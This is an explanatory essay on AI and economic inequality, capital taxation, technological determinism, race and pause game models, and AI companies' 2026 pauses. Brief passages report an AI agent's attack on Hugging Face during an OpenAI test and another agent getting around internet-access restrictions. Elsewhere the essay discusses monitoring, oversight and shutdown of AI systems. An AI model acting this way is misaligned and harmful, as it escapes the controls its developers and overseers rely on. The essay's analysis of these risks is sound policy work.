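Suppose output grew a hundredfold and all of it went to shareholders in these proportions. The poorest half would together receive as much as the whole country earns now, which is twice today's average income for each of them. But 42% of Americans owned no stock in 2022, so without transfers they would get nothing. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which are of little use to an automated economy.

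The gaps would then widen. Suppose two families each start with $1 million and earn 20% a year, but one reinvests 90% of its returns and the other reinvests half. After 50 years, the first has about $3.9 billion, the second has about $117 million, and a third family that started with nothing still has nothing. The second family is very rich by present standards, but its share of the first two families' combined wealth has fallen from 50% to about 3%.

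The rich may also have access to better investments. Private companies, which small investors usually can't buy into, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been bringing modern equipment to workers who lacked it.

Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) lists some of the factors these forecasts depend on, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, and who ultimately pays a tax. For example, if customers kept spending a fixed share of their income on human services, wages would still spread some of the gains.

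### What would keep property and transfers secure

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a highly progressive tax on capital. They think automation would make redistribution easier in some ways, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to encourage hard work by letting people keep most of what they earn, and voters tend to find inequality from inherited wealth less fair than inequality from work.

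If a country raises its tax, investors can put their new money elsewhere. An investor who started with equal amounts in two countries could have twice as much in the one with lower taxes after about a decade if returns are 5% a year, or within a year if they are 100%. A tax haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it, so the tax would need strong international coordination.

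Land can't be moved to avoid taxes, but Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so taxing them wouldn't stop inequality from growing. The tax could still keep people alive. If the economy were a hundred times larger and the share stayed at 5%, natural resources would earn five times today's world income. Preventing poverty could therefore be much easier than preventing extreme inequality.

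Drago and Laine are less hopeful about redistribution. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history that concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never from political choice. This is good evidence that political choice is unlikely to bring radical equality, but weaker evidence that it is unlikely to bring a 1% tax that would leave the rich almost as rich as before.

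Even a cheap transfer needs someone to enforce it. Property rights depend on courts and police, and governments have often seized property or revoked rights. AI-run companies would probably want courts to uphold their contracts with each other, but a legal system can protect some owners and not others. Kulveit and colleagues cite Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz's warning that people in an AI economy might be too weak to preserve their property rights.

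Trammell and Patel answer that people can have power without being needed for production, because they may still be able to cause enough destruction to demand a say. Economic usefulness gave people this power as a by-product, much as physical work once kept them fit. Now that fewer people do physical work, some go to the gym. Trammell and Patel suggest that a society could likewise find deliberate ways to keep power widely shared.

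In a comment on *Capital in the 22nd Century*, someone who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* objects that weapons such as engineered viruses endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. If such weapons gave the public leverage, the state would also have a reason to want a smaller, more closely controlled population. The objection fits the bargaining model of war, in which people gain from being able to hurt the other side but lose if they would suffer most of the damage themselves. The general point about the gym still holds, but it requires a better source of power than the threat of a plague.

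Owners could also lose influence without anyone breaking the law. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. If a family's land doubles in value while total wealth grows a hundredfold, its share of the total falls by 98%. A fund that owned part of every company would avoid this only if it could buy into new companies. Millidge expects AI systems to know better than people which new assets will matter, and so to end up owning nearly everything.

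### Loyal advisers, pensioners and voters

That prediction assumes that AI systems invest for themselves. If they are aligned with their owners, they could instead invest and vote at shareholder meetings on people's behalf, and explain new laws to them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that an AI economy would be too fast and complicated for people to oversee, but someone with a loyal adviser wouldn't have to follow every transaction. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing such "AI delegates".

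If most AI systems faithfully represented individual people, much of what looked like AI influence would be human influence. This is a strong reply for people who own something, but an adviser can't invest money its client doesn't have, or make a government need that client's support. Even for clients with money, the only way to preserve their share of wealth might be to reinvest nearly everything, leaving them little to live on. And if AI-made culture had changed what people wanted, a loyal adviser would help them get it, whether or not it was good for them.

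Another objection is that rights don't depend on work even now. Children, pensioners and many disabled people don't have jobs, yet most countries don't take away their property or let them starve. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these groups live in societies that still depend on human workers, who are often their relatives. Workers also expect to grow old, so they have a selfish reason to protect pensions. If nobody worked, no such group would be left to protect the rest, and people would have to rely on laws and habits of decency. Those might be enough, especially when helping people would cost so little, but we can't tell from how pensioners are treated today.

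Finally, voters could act while governments still need them. For example, they could set up public funds that own shares in AI companies or require human control of the police and army. Norway's experience suggests that institutions built before a windfall can survive it. Kulveit and colleagues expect many limits on AI to be temporary, because rules that sacrifice more profit create a stronger incentive to evade them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't. A public fund is less exposed to this problem than a ban because it changes who receives the profits without limiting the country's use of AI.

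However, in models where machines take over one task at a time, wages may peak just before they collapse, so voters might feel the least need for protection when they have the most power to demand it. A later government could also repeal any protections they won. The safest measures would therefore give people continuing control, for example through voting shares and security forces that can't act without human consent, rather than only promising future payments.

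## Whether building and deploying such AI can be avoided

Voters who want to protect themselves could also refuse to let anyone build AI that replaces them. Many people think this choice is an illusion, because any firm or country that held back would lose to one that didn't. This view is a form of technological determinism, the idea that technology follows a path that people can do little to change.

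### The determinist case

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the bottom. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

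They argue, in part, that inventions tend to arrive as soon as they are possible. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies with no contact also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, they had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a professional army, much like the Spanish.

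These cases show that few inventions depend on one person. If Bell had given up, people would still have had telephones. But nobody was trying to stop both Bell and Gray, so we can learn little from the example about what happens when people try to stop everyone from building a technology.

Competition gives determinists a stronger argument. A state that turns down a technology risks defeat if the technology makes its rivals richer or better armed, so competition favours countries that adopt it, just as Hendrycks says it favours firms that do. This process works best over long periods, since a country with no close rival may be free to ignore a technology for decades.

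Barnett and colleagues accept that people can restrain a technology that has good substitutes. The United States could neglect nuclear power because it had coal and gas. They think nuclear weapons are a better test because nothing else is nearly as powerful. Many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Barnett and colleagues conclude that people fail to prevent a technology when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages, and they expect AI to offer such advantages.

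Luke Drago, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, disagrees. In *Technocalvinism*, he points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, although even a handcart would have helped the slaves who carried their goods. *No True Scotland* collects similar cases from premodern societies as evidence that technology could have developed in more ways than we tend to assume. The Aztec example is awkward for both sides, though, because the Aztecs did without carts for centuries, but the Spanish conquered them within about two years of landing. Smallpox and local allies mattered far more than wheels, but the conquest shows how a more powerful rival can end a society's freedom to make its own choices.

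Drago also objects that the determinist claim is unfalsifiable, because determinists can say that any technology people developed offered a decisive advantage and any technology they didn't develop lacked one. This objection is fair when determinists choose their examples afterwards. They can avoid it by saying in advance how large and how quick an advantage has to be to count as decisive, but then a single technology that met the standard and that people still declined would refute them.

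Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, raises another objection in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. Kulveit accepts that humanity isn't very coordinated today, but says the determinists ignore the possibility that it will become more coordinated. If it does, past failures to control technology would be a poor guide to the future.

### A race with fewer precautions

A race could be dangerous even if every competitor wanted to avoid disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ wins. Its AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where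 $e$ measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

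$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, when $\mu$ is 1, meaning that dropping every precaution makes up for the largest possible gap in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
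|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams or more enmity between them. The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. But when enmity is 0.5, teams that know everyone's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own, because a leader that knows it is well ahead has less reason to cut corners. Treaty inspectors who reveal each team's progress could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on the enmity between teams and on how much skill matters. Keeping capabilities secret also makes it harder for teams to trust one another.

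The danger falls when skill matters more than risk-taking. If $\mu$, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, is 2, two teams with an enmity of 1 and no information take no risks.

But no team in the model can stay out of the race or agree to wait, so the results show how dangerous a race could be, not that a race is unavoidable. The model also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to go slowly enough.

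### How much depends on the payoffs

Suppose two developers can each pause or race. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one pauses, it gets 0. Whether they can avoid a race depends on the payoff to a developer that races while the other pauses.

| | A lone racer gets 4 | A lone racer gets 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice if the other pauses | Race | Pause |
| Best choice if the other races | Race | Race |
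| Stable outcomes | Both race | Both pause, or both race |

If a developer that races alone gets 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Salib and Goldstein describe between humans and AI, because each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. But a developer that races alone might get only 2, because a disaster caused by its AI would harm it too. In that case, neither developer would gain by breaking a joint pause. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

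In a stag hunt, whether a developer should pause depends on how much it trusts the other to pause. If it thinks the other will pause with probability $q$, its expected payoff is $3q$ from pausing and $1+q$ from racing, so it should pause when $q$ is above 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust would make pausing worthwhile.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses a similar game to question whether AI development is an arms race. Two players have 10 units each. Building AI costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, both players lose all 10 units with probability $p$. On average, building alone gains a player $9-20p$, which is positive only if $p$ is below 45%. If the other player is building, a player loses $1+10p$ on average by building and 10 by holding back, so building is better if $p$ is below 90%.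 Below 45%, both players should race. Between 45% and 90%, each should do what the other does, and above 90% neither should build.

Grace works through the case where $p$ is 50% and stresses that the numbers are invented. The loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If we raise that loss from 10 to 1,000, building alone is worthwhile only when $p$ is below about 0.9%, while the upper threshold stays at 90%. The game is then a stag hunt for nearly every estimate of the risk that people take seriously.

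Whether a country should rush to build advanced AI also depends on how much it fears a rival's victory. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, imagines a country that expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose it values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, and surviving a joint slowdown at halfway between a world it leads and one its rival leads. If the rival is going slowly, the country should rush only if it values a world led by its rival at less than about 1/9.

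Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, adds that some governments and companies may not believe in the danger. They would race whatever anyone else did, and wouldn't want a joint pause even if someone could enforce it. Much therefore depends on what governments and companies believe about the risk, and new evidence can change those beliefs.

The stag hunt answers the power-seeking argument better than it answers the economic one. Extinction would kill the developers too, but a company that automates its workforce doesn't bear the loss of wages. Its payoff from racing alone may be closer to 4 than to 2, at least until its customers run out of money. Restraining automation to protect wages would therefore depend more on laws and less on companies' fear for themselves.

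### Technologies that people held back

Grace argues that people often hold back valuable technologies over safety or ethical concerns. The United States banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country has pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, although no treaty binds them all. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes there.

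Economic incentives can also be weaker than they look. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930, yet nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

AI differs from these cases in important ways. Barnett and colleagues say that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country much advantage, so one generation without it proves little. Penicillin was neglected partly because few people saw its potential, whereas AI companies are sure their products could be valuable. Some restraint was also temporary. In the 1970s, biologists agreed to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, but most of this work resumed once they had safety guidelines.

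Weapons are a closer comparison, because holding back can leave a country vulnerable to its rivals. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but none has used one in war since 1945, so building a technology doesn't make using it inevitable. However, a nuclear weapon can deter an enemy without being launched, whereas an AI system is of little use unless it is run. The record on biological weapons is more discouraging, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then secretly expanded its programme.

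An agreement on AI might be easier to check, at least at first, because the most advanced AI currently needs large data centres and chips from a very specific supply chain. Carlsmith considers this a significant source of leverage. By contrast, the American government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because anyone could send the software over the internet. But a given level of AI performance is getting cheaper every year, so control over chips would probably delay AI rather than stop it permanently. Enforcing limits worldwide could also concentrate a great deal of power in whoever enforced them.

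People can sometimes change the direction of a technology without banning anything. Drago gives the example of renewable energy, which governments subsidised before it could compete with fossil fuels. He wants investors and researchers to give similar early support to AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. He thinks researchers have some influence over this, since so few people can advance the field that Meta reportedly offered a billion dollars to one researcher, who turned it down.

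One weakness of the comparison is that electricity from a solar panel is as useful as electricity from coal, but a person with an AI tool may not keep up with AI that works alone. Barnett and colleagues point out that someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once. Drago himself thinks the opportunity may be brief, because people who have lost their jobs can't pay for tools to help them compete. Researchers would also lose their influence if AI could do their work.

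Restraint may be worthwhile even if it can't last forever. Grace suspects that people treat any temporary delay as no delay at all. Barnett and colleagues allow that delay may be possible, but they oppose it because it would postpone medical cures and other benefits. On their view, people may have some choice over when advanced AI arrives, and so over how much they understand about it by then.

### Slow adoption

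Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will spread quickly enough to take control from people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Electricity took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the adoption of AI to be similarly slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence of safety.

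They also reject the idea that people must either align a superintelligence perfectly or lose control. Organisations can limit an AI system's access, monitor and audit it, and build in ways to stop it. They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work, and they expect companies to have commercial reasons to pay for it, since a system nobody can control is a poor product.

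Hospitals, banks and courts each decide what to hand over to AI, and they can stop at different points. This is a good argument against treating deployment as one decision that a race forces on everyone. But slow adoption elsewhere doesn't slow down the AI companies, which can use a system as soon as they have built it. For example, the attack on Hugging Face happened during one of OpenAI's own tests.

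Adoption can be slow and still become widespread, as it did when factories electrified. If firms run mostly by AI have a lasting advantage, they could replace cautious firms without persuading any of them to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest as a reason to expect decades in which to pass laws and improve supervision. It is less reassuring about what happens if supervisors eventually cost employers more than they are worth.

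### Pauses and promises in 2026

Carlsmith describes two ways an AI company can hold back on its own. It can use up a lead over its rivals by spending the time on safety, or it can drop out and fall behind. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had abandoned this pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This is some evidence for the determinists, since a company known for its concern about safety would no longer promise to fall behind.

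Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In September, after another of its agents got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported that the company had also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

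OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals to agree to do the same. This is hard to explain if racing is always the better choice. It makes more sense if a model its developer can't control is a danger to the developer too. But these pauses weren't very demanding tests of restraint. The first lasted only weeks, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it held back the successor. The company also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

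On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The other two would do more to slow AI down, but they need the agreement of companies and governments that may not give it. Mark Zuckerberg soon suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models because of safety concerns.

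Governments have so far agreed to much less than a pause. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors but that no court can enforce. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) describes the two countries' plans for further talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither the accord nor the agreement between the United States and China limits what anyone may build. Talks could still matter if the two countries are in a stag hunt, where each would pause only if it expected the other to.

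As of early October, competition hasn't prevented companies from pausing briefly when their own systems alarmed them, but nobody has shown that a company or country will hold back for years while a rival catches up.

### What would have to go wrong

Even if someone will certainly build advanced AI, humanity could survive in other ways. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort the possibilities into four "survival stories":

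- **Plateau:** AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Ban:** people prevent anyone from building such AI.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the risk is about 6%. At 90% each, it is 66%. If a ban is certain to fail, the 6% risk rises only to 12.5%, so someone who thinks advanced AI will inevitably be built need not expect it to destroy humanity.

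Leonard Dung objects that the list may be incomplete, in which case this method gives only an upper bound on the risk. For example, well-aligned AI systems might restrain the others without much human oversight. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story, but doubt that they have missed many others. If 60% of superintelligent systems turned out to be aligned and bargained peacefully with the rest, humanity might keep about 60% of all resources, which a cautious person would prefer to a 60% chance of keeping everything. But the systems might fight, or the aligned ones might be weaker because of the restrictions that keep them safe.

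Survival is also a low standard. Kate Vredenburgh points out that competition with AI could leave people alive but with too few resources to live well. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of existential risk excludes this outcome, but reply that AI systems competing for resources would have little reason to stop once people had only enough to survive. That may be true of systems that control humanity, but people could also end up near subsistence because their wages fell and their governments paid them too little.

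Cappelen and colleagues are doubtful about a global ban. They suggest that campaigners could use a serious AI accident to win support for one, without causing or allowing accidents. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred think mass unemployment might be a more promising trigger. But Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of workers' unrest leading to a permanent ban on automating an industry. The Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed. The nearest thing to a success is in New Jersey, where an old law inspired partly by worries about automation still prevents drivers from pumping their own petrol.

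Unrest in Europe would also do little to change the law in China or the United States, and a country without a ban would probably grow faster than those with one. Another problem with waiting for unemployment to rise is that AI becomes harder to remove as an economy relies on it more.

A temporary ban wouldn't count as one of the four survival stories, because Cappelen and colleagues consider risks over thousands of years. But it could make alignment and oversight more likely to succeed. Suppose there is no plateau and someone eventually builds extremely powerful AI. If alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of failing, the risk that both fail is 25%. If a ban delayed the technology by ten years, and research in that time reduced each chance to 30%, the risk would fall to 9%.
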